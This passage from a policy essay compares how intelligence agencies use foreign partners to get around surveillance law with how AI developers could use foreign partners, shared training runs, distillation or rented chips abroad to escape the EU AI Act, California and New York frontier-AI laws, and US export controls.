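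Equal treatment is only as good as the domestic rules it copies. In the same judgment, the court unanimously held that Britain's own bulk interception under RIPA had violated Article 8, partly because ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants.

The judges considered only material that Britain had requested, after the government told them that unrequested intercepts were rare. Human Rights Watch, which had intervened in the case, was disappointed in 2018 that they had avoided the question of unrequested material. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the network of European human rights institutions argued before the Grand Chamber that the distinction was breaking down because agencies used to exchange finished reports and increasingly exchange raw data by automated means. This makes it hard to tell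 whether the data received falls within the original request. Partners such as the Five Eyes share by default, so very little of what they exchange has been requested.

A coalition of other interveners proposed a simpler rule, that a state should not obtain from abroad what it could not lawfully capture itself. The court did not adopt it. The rule is attractive, but an agency often cannot lawfully tap a cable in another country, though that country's own police can. Read literally, the rule would prevent Britain from receiving a French warning about a bomb plot if the French had learned of it from a lawful wiretap in Lyon.

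On the same day, the Grand Chamber decided *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, brought by a Swedish legal charity. This case concerned the material a state sends to foreign partners. Swedish law let the signals agency share material without requiring anyone to consider the privacy of the people in it. The judges counted this among the defects that put Sweden's system in breach of Article 8. In *Big Brother Watch*, they added that a state transferring bulk intercepts must make sure the recipient can prevent abuse, though the recipient's protections need not match the state's own.

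Neither judgment makes a receiving state responsible for how an ally collects intelligence. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal had taken the same view in 2014, when Amnesty International argued that Britain had a duty to prevent American interception, or at least to refuse the intercepted material. The judges found no authority for such a duty when a foreign state acts within its own jurisdiction.

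### German limits on cooperation

Germany's parliament responded to the Bad Aibling affair with a new statute in 2016, which Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists challenged. On 19 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the statute violated the constitution. It held that German authorities must respect the constitutional protection of telecommunications wherever they act and whoever they listen to, rejecting the government's argument that the protection did not extend to foreigners abroad.

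The German judgment addresses the root of the problem because it restricts the agency that supplies the information as well as the one that wants it, while the other reforms restrict only the latter. Two agencies can trade surveillance only if each is free to spy on the other's residents. If the BND must justify intercepting a Belgian in Belgium, it has less to offer a partner whose own law protects that Belgian.

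The judges accepted that Germany needs allies, but they required legislation to ensure that intelligence services could not use sharing to get around domestic limits. The BND must carefully check a partner's search terms, and the matches they produce, before sending results automatically. It also needs assurances about how the partner will use the data. It may hand over whole sets of traffic data (records of who contacted whom and when) only where there are signs of a specific threat. Given the volume of search terms at Bad Aibling, software will have to do most of this checking, so the safeguard's effectiveness will depend on how well the software works.

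The court gave parliament until the end of 2021 to change the law. An amended BND Act took effect in January 2022 and created the Independent Oversight Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat). Six senior judges on the council examine the legality of the BND's strategic surveillance before it starts, and a separate administrative branch inspects it afterwards. The council supervises only the BND, although the German armed forces also intercept communications. The judgment deals mainly with the intelligence Germany collects and sends, and much less with what it receives.

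### Legalisation in Canada

Canadian judges had refused to approve surveillance abroad because it might break foreign law, so CSIS had asked its allies for help without telling the judges. The Protection of Canada from Terrorists Act, passed in April 2015, lets a judge authorise CSIS to investigate threats outside Canada even where the activity would breach another country's law.

Parliament gave CSIS much of what it had wanted in 2007, which civil liberties groups could reasonably see as a reward for bad behaviour. But CSIS also lost its main reason for hiding its plans, and a judge who knows that allies will take part can set conditions on what CSIS tells them. The new warrant power does not mention allies, however. It does not specify when CSIS must disclose that a foreign agency will do the work or which details about a Canadian it may hand over, so the court still relies on CSIS to be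 candid about both.

CSIS was still not reliably candid with the court. In 2020 another Federal Court judge, Patrick Gleeson, found that the service had again breached its duty of candour by not disclosing that it had probably gathered some of the information in its warrant applications illegally. The case did not involve allied interception, but it suggests that the statute had not fixed the problems between CSIS and the court that *Re X* had exposed.

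In 2019, Parliament required ministers to issue directions to agencies for exchanges with foreign bodies that carry a substantial risk of mistreatment. The directions cover giving, requesting and using information, so they apply even to information an agency did not request, which most of the other reforms do not cover. Parliament also replaced the separate reviewers of CSIS and the signals agency with a single National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, whose staff can follow an operation from one service to the other. The old reviewers could not easily do this.

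### The third-party rule

These safeguards depend on overseers being able to see what two agencies shared, but a convention called the third-party rule often prevents this. Under the rule, a service that receives intelligence may not pass it on without the consent of the service that supplied it. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, calls this the dominant principle of international cooperation. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since a careless recipient could expose an informant or a method of interception, but many arrangements treat the recipient's own overseer as a third party.

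Suppose an inspector in country B finds a report from country A about one of B's residents. To find out whether B's intelligence service improperly asked for it, the inspector wants to see the messages that came with the report and perhaps the original intercept. Because A supplied this material, it can refuse to let the inspector see it. A's own inspector may see the whole file, but will probably find nothing wrong with it, because A's law does not protect B's residents. Both inspections end without a finding, although nobody has established that the exchange was proper.

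An essay on about:intel, a European forum on intelligence policy, argues that having to ask a foreign agency for permission damages oversight even before the agency replies. An inspector who must ask has lost some independence, and the agency is unlikely to agree. The Council of Europe's human rights commissioner has called on governments to exempt overseers from the third-party rule. In 2020, Germany's Constitutional Court required the government to frame its agreements with partners so that the oversight body does not count as a third party. This works only if allies accept those terms, and an ally that dislikes them can share less.

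### Cooperation between overseers

Overseers could in principle get around the third-party rule by each inspecting their own end of an exchange and comparing results. The oversight bodies of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland tried this with data exchanged about suspected jihadists, each working within its national mandate. In October 2018 they issued a joint statement on the difficulties. They had no specific legal basis for working together across borders, and the third-party rule limited what they could examine. Agencies were reluctant to reveal their methods, especially where several services had shared data, so the overseers struggled to judge whether an exchange was necessary and proportionate. National laws also treated citizens and foreigners differently, and some sharing was informal.

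The statement matters because it comes from officials with security clearances and legal powers, whereas most complaints about the third-party rule come from campaigners. According to About:intel's essay, New Zealand's Inspector-General at the time, Cheryl Gwyn, was also pursuing parallel investigations with foreign counterparts to examine "both or all 'ends'" of an operation, and wanted them to produce public reports.

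The Five Eyes countries have their own intelligence oversight council, FIORC. *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025) summarises its four days of meetings in London in October 2025. IPCO and Australia's Inspector-General presented a joint case study on the legal frameworks for sharing information overseas and the oversight problems they raise. Members revised the council's charter, gave tasks to working networks on law, technology and inspections, and planned to meet next in Wellington in December 2026.

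The published summary describes exchanges of views and practice but no joint inspection of a particular operation. Some of the discussion was classified, so members may do more than they publish. Even so, the overseers were still exploring in 2025 how to work together more closely, decades after the agencies began sharing almost everything.

### Gaps on record in Britain

IPCO's latest annual report, published in December 2025, identifies a gap in the law on material from allies. GCHQ receives intelligence reports from foreign partners, and some contain confidential or legally privileged information, such as a suspect's conversations with a lawyer. If GCHQ obtains such a conversation under its own warrant, it must notify a Judicial Commissioner or seek the Commissioner's approval, but the law gives the Commissioner no role when GCHQ receives or keeps one from a partner.

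GCHQ refers such material to a Judicial Commissioner anyway. On the report's evidence, GCHQ already does what the law ought to require, but it could lawfully stop at any time. Leveson asked the government to put the practice into statute, but Parliament's amending Act of 2024 did not. Where the safeguard applies, it is more than a formality, since the commissioners refused three of the 144 applications that public authorities made in 2024 to keep privileged material.

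An overseer may also meet resistance from its own government. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give Leveson certain Foreign Office assessments, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024. His office oversees about 600 public authorities on a 2025/26 budget of £15.31 million, roughly 4% less than the year before. He warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

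### Which reforms changed conduct

The German judgment is the most likely to have changed what an agency does, because the BND must now submit its surveillance to judges before it begins and has duties towards people it had treated as unprotected. Canada's statute probably changed conduct too, by bringing foreign operations before the courts, but it did so by permitting them. The Liberty judgments changed what the public knew and made the existing practice lawful from then on. Section 9 may have altered few actual decisions, since the parliamentary committee had found warrants in place for GCHQ's requests in 2013, but it turned a practice that officials could have abandoned into a duty.

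Nobody outside the American government can tell much about how well section 2.12 works, because a lack of known violations could mean that agencies obey the ban, rely on material they never requested, or break it undetected.

Past reviews suggest that overseers could settle such questions by checking an agency's account against a second record. The Canadian reviewer compared one affidavit with another, and Britain's parliamentary committee matched requests to warrants. To test whether a reform works, an overseer could sample what partners sent in a given year, including material nobody had requested, and try to trace each item back to a request and a legal authority.

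IPCO already does something like this for one kind of exchange. British agencies must follow published principles when they pass on or receive intelligence about detainees overseas, and the Commissioner checks how they apply them. For 2024 he reported high compliance and four cases in which officials had misapplied the principles, all of which he considered minor.

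## Finding what an AI rule attaches to

Section 9 of Britain's surveillance statute covers asking a foreign partner to intercept someone's messages, but apparently not asking for messages the partner already holds. That gap comes from a few words, and AI rules have similar gaps, mostly in their definitions. For each duty in a rule, a reviewer should establish who owes it, which connecting factor brings that person under the law, and at which stage of the model's life it applies. The reviewer can then reread the duty as if a foreign partner were doing the regulated activity. If nobody owes the duty in that case, and the result lawmakers wanted to prevent can still occur, the rule has a gap.

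Each duty in a statute has to be checked separately because one statute can attach its duties in several ways. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model to a third party. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Suppose a large Californian developer gives an unreleased model to its subsidiary in Singapore for office work. The statute does not define "third party". If the subsidiary is one, the developer has deployed the model and must publish a report. Otherwise the use is internal, and the developer must at most send the state a confidential summary.

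### Five connecting factors

| Connecting factor | What brings an activity under the law | Arrangement abroad that escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the work | Someone trains, tests or runs the model in the country | A partner does that step elsewhere and sends back the weights or results |
| Developer's identity or headquarters | The developer is incorporated or managed in the country | A separate foreign company develops the model |
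| Place of sale | Someone supplies the model to customers in the country | The developer uses the model only internally, or sells it only elsewhere |
| Place of effects | The model harms or affects people in the country | A partner with no staff or assets in the country runs the model, so the law applies but is hard to enforce |
| Control of the chips | The country's companies make, own or export the chips | The partner uses chips from another supplier, or rents chips where the law covers only shipments |

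A rule based on where a model is sold gives a regulator strong leverage over a finished product, since most foreign developers want access to a rich market, but it doesn't cover a model that nobody sells. A rule based on where a model has effects can in principle reach any developer, but in practice the regulator must trace the harm to a particular model, usually after it has happened. A rule based on where a company has its headquarters can cover the company's conduct worldwide. But a subsidiary is normally a separate legal person, so a duty on "companies established here" does not bind a foreign subsidiary unless the statute covers subsidiaries too.

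How easily a company can escape a duty also depends heavily on how the statute combines its factors. If the duty applies to anyone who trains, sells or operates a model in the country, a company must move all three abroad to escape it. If it applies only to someone who both trains and sells there, moving either one is enough.

### The EU's market test

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on place of sale. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The provider can be established anywhere, but one outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market.

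This definition handles outsourced training well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat company A as the provider if A has company B develop a model and then places it on the market. A Paris firm therefore would not avoid the provider's obligations by hiring a laboratory in Dubai to do the training. Moving its headquarters to Dubai would not help either, as long as it kept selling in Europe.

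The Act is weaker where there is no sale. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. This exception covers only processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which helps explain why the treatment of internal use of frontier models is still disputed.

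The European Commission treats internal use as placing on the market unless it meets both of the recital's conditions. A developer in Singapore whose model screens applicants for its Dublin office would probably be covered. If the model only wrote training code in Singapore, the developer could argue that the model was not covered, even if that code helped produce a later model for sale in Europe. Separate provisions cover AI systems whose outputs people use in the Union, and exclude research and testing before release.

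The heaviest duties, which include evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could still be included. Estimates of training compute need only be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a provider could honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 1.17 × 10^25.

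A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Because developers allocate computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run starts. This works for a company that already plans to sell in Europe, but a company with no such plan has no obvious duty to notify and may finish training before it decides to sell there.

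A developer can also deliberately keep its model out of Europe. Suppose it supplies the model to a company outside the Union, which builds it into a product that it sells in Europe. The European Commission regards the original developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded use and distribution in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the company selling the product becomes the provider and owes the duties, but that company may be a small firm that took no part in the training and cannot describe the data. The Commission's guidelines give no examples of sufficient wording and leave open whether the developer must also block European users.

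The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Modified models in the EU

Companies often further train models made by others. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is further training that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in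 exceptional circumstances".

The one-third threshold can miss large changes when several companies work on one model. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and three unrelated companies in turn each add 9 × 10^24. The final model has used 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly half of it after the original provider finished. But none of the three companies is a provider on this criterion, because each added less than a third of the original compute, which is 10^25 FLOP.

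A model can also cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone clearly becoming responsible for it. For example, one company might train a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another might add 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the indicative criterion, and the first company supplied only the smaller model. This can happen with any base model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. It matters little for current frontier models, which are far larger.

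The Commission could close both gaps, since it assesses each case individually and the fraction is only an indication. If the later companies act on behalf of the original provider, their work counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the original provider is responsible for all of it. Control of the weights may also affect who is considered to have made a change, for example when a customer trains a model further through the developer's interface and never holds a copy. Companies that really are independent of each other therefore have the best chance of using the gaps.

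### Developers and affiliates in California and New York

California's and New York's laws attach first to a developer. In California, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, with the same two thresholds. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original version also required computing costs above $100 million. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

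The word "initiated" makes the rule harder to evade by outsourcing, because a company that orders a training run from a foreign contractor has arguably initiated it. But DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law. A firm that licenses a finished model from an independent foreign developer therefore owes none of these duties itself.

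The revenue test determines which duties a developer has. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large one must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report and tell the state about risks from internal use. Both states count affiliates' revenue, which prevents a rich parent from putting its research into a subsidiary with no income and claiming that the subsidiary is small.

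A joint venture is harder to classify. Suppose three technology companies each own a third of a new laboratory abroad, and none can direct it alone. Affiliation depends on control, but the California Legislature did not specify what percentage of ownership amounts to control. If none of the three controls the laboratory, its owners are not its affiliates. The laboratory may have no revenue of its own in its first year, so it could train a frontier model and owe only the basic duties, even if each owner earns tens of billions of dollars a year. The EU's definition of a provider depends on who has the model developed and puts a name on it, and does not mention affiliates.

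The two states differ more on territory. New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It therefore covers a developer that trains a model in Norway and sells it to a bank in Manhattan, and probably one whose staff in New York use an unreleased model. California's law has no equivalent clause, so the statute leaves unclear how far it reaches a developer with no Californian operations. New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, which California does not. A reviewer applying New York's Act should check whether a university partner is doing its own research or training a model for a company.

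New York has a better way of finding the developers it regulates. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew it every two years or when ownership changes. DWT reports that the statement must name certain beneficial owners, who may be the only visible link between a local company and a foreign partner. Officials can fine developers $1,000 a day for failing to file. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that California has no such register. It also finds that both states require safety frameworks to cover models that developers use "extensively" inside the company, but that neither state defines the word. A developer that spreads its internal use across several affiliates could dispute whether any of them uses the model extensively.

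These definitions may not last. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The administration's National Policy Framework then called for federal law to displace state AI laws, including those that regulate AI development. In April 2026 DWT thought both states' laws could be prime targets. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so removing these duties would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. If Congress replaces them, a reviewer will have to repeat the test on the federal text, because a national law could use the same 10^26 threshold but bind different people.

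### Counting a shared training run

When companies in several countries train one model together, applying a compute threshold requires deciding both whether to add up their contributions and who owes the duty if the total exceeds the threshold. Suppose a law requires a licence for training above 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and three unrelated companies in different countries train one model in turn, each contributing 10^26 FLOP.

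| Stage | Company's own compute | Model's total so far | Over the threshold per company? | Over the threshold per model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the base model | 10^26 | 10^26 | No | No |
| B trains it further | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | No | No, exactly at the threshold |
| C completes it | 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

If the regulator counts per company, nobody needs a licence for a model 50% over the threshold. Counting per model brings the finished model within the law but does not settle who should have applied for the licence. If the duty falls on whoever pushes the total over the threshold, only C owes it, although A and B did just as much of the work. The partners can then run the last stage in a country with no licensing law. If the threshold were "at least" 2 × 10^26, B would be responsible instead, because the total reaches exactly that figure at the end of B's stage.

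Lawmakers can cover A earlier by also counting planned training. California's definition includes computing power that a developer "intends to use", and the EU's duty to notify begins when a provider knows that its model will pass the threshold. If A has signed a contract under which B and C will continue the work, A's regulator can show from the start that the total will be 3 × 10^26. Without a contract, A can say that it planned a model of 10^26 and that B's interest came later.

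The companies might also train at the same time, with each running part of the computation in its own data centre. No company then does the last stage, and the total computation passes the threshold during the joint run. If a consortium has a model developed and places it on the Union market, the European Commission would usually treat the coordinator as the provider, or sometimes the consortium itself. Either way, officials would have someone to contact, but a coordinator with few assets might be unable to pay a fine.

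California's law is ambiguous about shared runs. The threshold applies to the model's total, but the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". If three partners contribute 9 × 10^25 operations each, the model's total is 2.7 × 10^26, well over the threshold. Under a literal reading, though, none of the partners has used enough computing power to be a frontier developer. The statute adds together affiliates' revenue but not their computing power, so three subsidiaries of one parent could make the same argument. A court might well reject the subsidiaries' argument, since a parent that ordered all three stages has initiated the training and intended the total, but three independent companies would have a better case.

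*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. A, B and C would then have a combined total of 3 × 10^26, wherever each did its share. This works only if an agreement between them can be found, and partners who know the rule have a reason not to sign one.

A could instead release the model's weights openly, and B could download them like anyone else. Casper and colleagues generally leave free, openly available models out of the count, because these models' history is often impossible to trace and everyone already has access to them. To limit abuse, they suggest that regulators still count a model that the same developer released recently, for example within the previous six months. Since "developer" includes formal partners, this would catch A and B if they had a contract.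 The EU's approach is stricter on this point, because a new model's total includes the compute behind any existing weights that go into it, even when developers merge several separately trained models into one.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation, so whether it crosses a licensing threshold can depend on whether regulators count the teacher's training. Suppose a partner abroad trains a teacher with 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^25 to generate text from it. A developer at home then trains a student on that text with 4 × 10^25. The student's training is well under the licensing threshold of 2 × 10^26, and adding the text generation brings the total to only 5 × 10^25. Adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 3 × 10^26, which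 is over the threshold.

The European Commission uses the middle figure. A developer must count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but not the computation used to train the teacher or to generate publicly accessible data. In this example, the student would still exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. California's definition mentions only the original training run and later modifications, not teachers or synthetic data, so the student would probably fall below its threshold of 10^26.

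Casper and colleagues would count the computation used to train a teacher model if the developer or its formal partners trained it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned, so the full cost was much higher. A law that accepted such figures would encourage developers to put most of their computation into an uncounted teacher, and a home regulator would find a teacher trained abroad especially hard to detect.

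However, counting every teacher model in full would be excessive. Thousands of firms pay for answers from commercial models and use some of those answers as training data. If each firm had to add the commercial model's entire training run to its own, a small business could be classed as a frontier developer for training a customer-service tool. When the teacher comes from an outside provider, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate of the computation used to generate the answers, with an itemised report that officials could audit. They also recommend a separate threshold based on cost, because a developer that does not know how much computation it bought will still know how much it paid. Treating a partner's teacher differently from a supplier's seems right, but a regulator can do so only if it knows how the two companies are related.

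### Regulating the company instead of the model

These counting problems are one reason *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to companies. Its sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Officials would then not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins.

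Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly below the 10^26 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed the same month. Models of this kind also improve when they use more computation to answer a question, and training compute does not include that computation. Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold, or fail to protect an algorithm that would let a rival state build its own powerful model.

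Two jurisdictions can also set the same numerical threshold but cover different models. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers must decide whether to count the repeated work. They must also decide what to do when a developer uses a covered model to find a more efficient design, then trains a smaller model with that design. If two jurisdictions decide differently, the same model can be covered in one and exempt in the other, and a developer with partners in both can choose between them.

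California and New York already combine the two approaches. They use a model's training compute and a company's revenue to decide who is covered, then impose some duties on the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard a mixed design as a possible step towards full company-based regulation. They also acknowledge that their own approach would miss small developers if dangerous capabilities became cheap.

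Their proposal would solve part of the problem with shared training. If A, B and C each spend $1.5 billion a year on research, all three are covered, however they divide the computation. But if each spends $900 million, none is covered, even though they spend $2.7 billion together. Partners could therefore stay under a spending threshold the same way they could stay under a computation threshold, by splitting the total among themselves.

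Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might split itself into smaller companies, but they argue that American law has long dealt with such tricks. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company they have misused, and banking regulators apply tests of common control. They add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt to divide one of them would be obvious. This is a good answer for a company that splits itself at home, but a weaker one for A, B and C, which have no common owner and are not pretending to be separate. It also depends on foreign accounts and ownership records, which a home court may be unable to obtain, especially if the parent company is foreign.

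Spending is also harder to compare across borders than computation. If a foreign government gives a laboratory free use of its chips and electricity, a very large training run may hardly appear in the laboratory's accounts. A FLOP threshold would still cover that run if somebody reported it.

A more basic weakness is that a rule based only on where a company has its headquarters stops applying when the company moves, whereas the EU's market test applies as long as the company sells in Europe. Leaving the United States would be difficult for a frontier developer, but the developer could weaken a spending rule while staying. An independent partner abroad could take over the expensive research and license the finished models back to the developer. The sample definition counts spending on activities intended to develop or train advanced models, and licence fees for a finished model would not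 obviously qualify. The American company's counted spending could then fall below $1 billion while it still used models as powerful as those it used to build.

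## Training on rented computing power abroad

American export controls avoid most of these counting problems because they apply to chips. A frontier training run needs thousands of advanced chips, American companies design the best ones, and the US government can require a licence to ship them to a particular country. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has used this power to keep the most capable chips out of China. But until BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent the same chips in other countries and bring home the models they trained on them.

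Training on rented computing power abroad is the most fully publicly documented case of foreign partners undercutting an AI rule. The United States is trying to restrain foreign companies in this case, whereas a domestic licensing law restrains a country's own developers. In both cases, the partner lawfully supplies a result that the rule was meant to prevent.

### Why renting was not an export

Suppose an American supplier sells 5,000 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for training, to a Malaysian company with a data centre in Johor. Before November 2026, the sale needed no licence because the controls in force restricted neither Malaysia nor the buyer. The company rents them all to a developer in Shanghai, whose engineers log in from their office, upload their training data, train a model for two months and download the weights. The chips stay in Johor, so only data and weights cross the Chinese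 border, and neither came from the United States.

BIS had long accepted that renting out remote computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS said that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud service was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. It likewise saw no export when a company let foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

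This reasoning works better for software than for training chips. A user who cannot download a program does not have it, but a developer wants a training chip only for its computations and can get all of them by renting. The 2022 controls therefore had much the same weakness as British interception law, which required a warrant to intercept messages but not to receive them from an ally.

### Attempts to close the gap, 2023 to 2026

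The original controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS addressed this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China). This headquarters test stopped purchases through affiliates but did not cover the Johor data centre, whose owner is Malaysian.

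In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with conditions that varied by country, and would have indirectly limited renting by restricting how many chips reached places like Malaysia. It also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a cloud provider could be accused of aiding a violation if a customer trained a model on its servers and then exported the weights without a licence, so providers should ask customers about such plans beforehand.

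Exporters had 120 days from publication on 15 January to comply. In May, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that American industry and several allies had protested against it. BIS formally repealed the rule only eighteen months after the announcement.

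The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its new worldwide licence requirement, so when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, exporters could not tell whether the older test still applied. BIS settled the question only on 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the test had applied all along and that companies still needed a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" in the intervening year, during which companies may have broken the law without realising it. When regulators fold a working anti-circumvention clause into a larger and more controversial rule, opponents of the larger rule may bring down both.

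The guidance did not touch renting. It also let genuine data centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

Meanwhile, American policy on direct sales to China had loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, made it possible to export some advanced chips to Chinese buyers, subject to customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. President Trump approved sales of the H200, which is closely related to the H100, but the newer Blackwell chips remained barred.

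In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that obtaining the hardware would have been an offence, but using it remotely would not. Stanciuc also cites Bloomberg's reporting that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department.

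A few days later, enforcement staff at BIS began a review and listed the countries where black markets smuggled restricted chips into China. They also listed the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely, even though this was legal. The Commerce Department had already shelved several draft rules, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand. It was also unclear whether BIS had any power over cloud contracts, since its authority had developed around the movement of goods. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to give it that power, but the Senate had not.

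The administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The rule followed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. The legal gap had been publicly known for years, so politics probably explains the timing better than any new legal analysis.

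### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can still comment until 19 January 2027.

BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will rent them out in a particular way, but it did not declare the rental itself to be an export. The American supplier needs a licence and the Johor company may need one too, but the Shanghai developer does not. Regulating the chips' end use left BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 partly intact and probably made the rule easier to defend in court than a direct ban on cloud contracts.

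The exporter, or whoever passes the chips on later, breaches this section only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use at the time of the transaction. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of that use, which officials can infer if someone disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A supplier therefore cannot protect itself by never asking the Johor company who its customers are, and BIS expects "robust due diligence" on ownership. But if the Johor company lies convincingly, the supplier probably has not breached this section.

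**Volume.** The rule applies only if the data centre provides access to more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of computing power. The 5,000 chips in Johor total about 79 million. A huge data centre that rents only a few hundred chips to Chinese customers stays below the threshold, because the rule concerns only the computing power those customers can use. BIS's explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The difference could matter to an operator with ten Chinese customers using 2 million units each, and a cautious operator would add them together.

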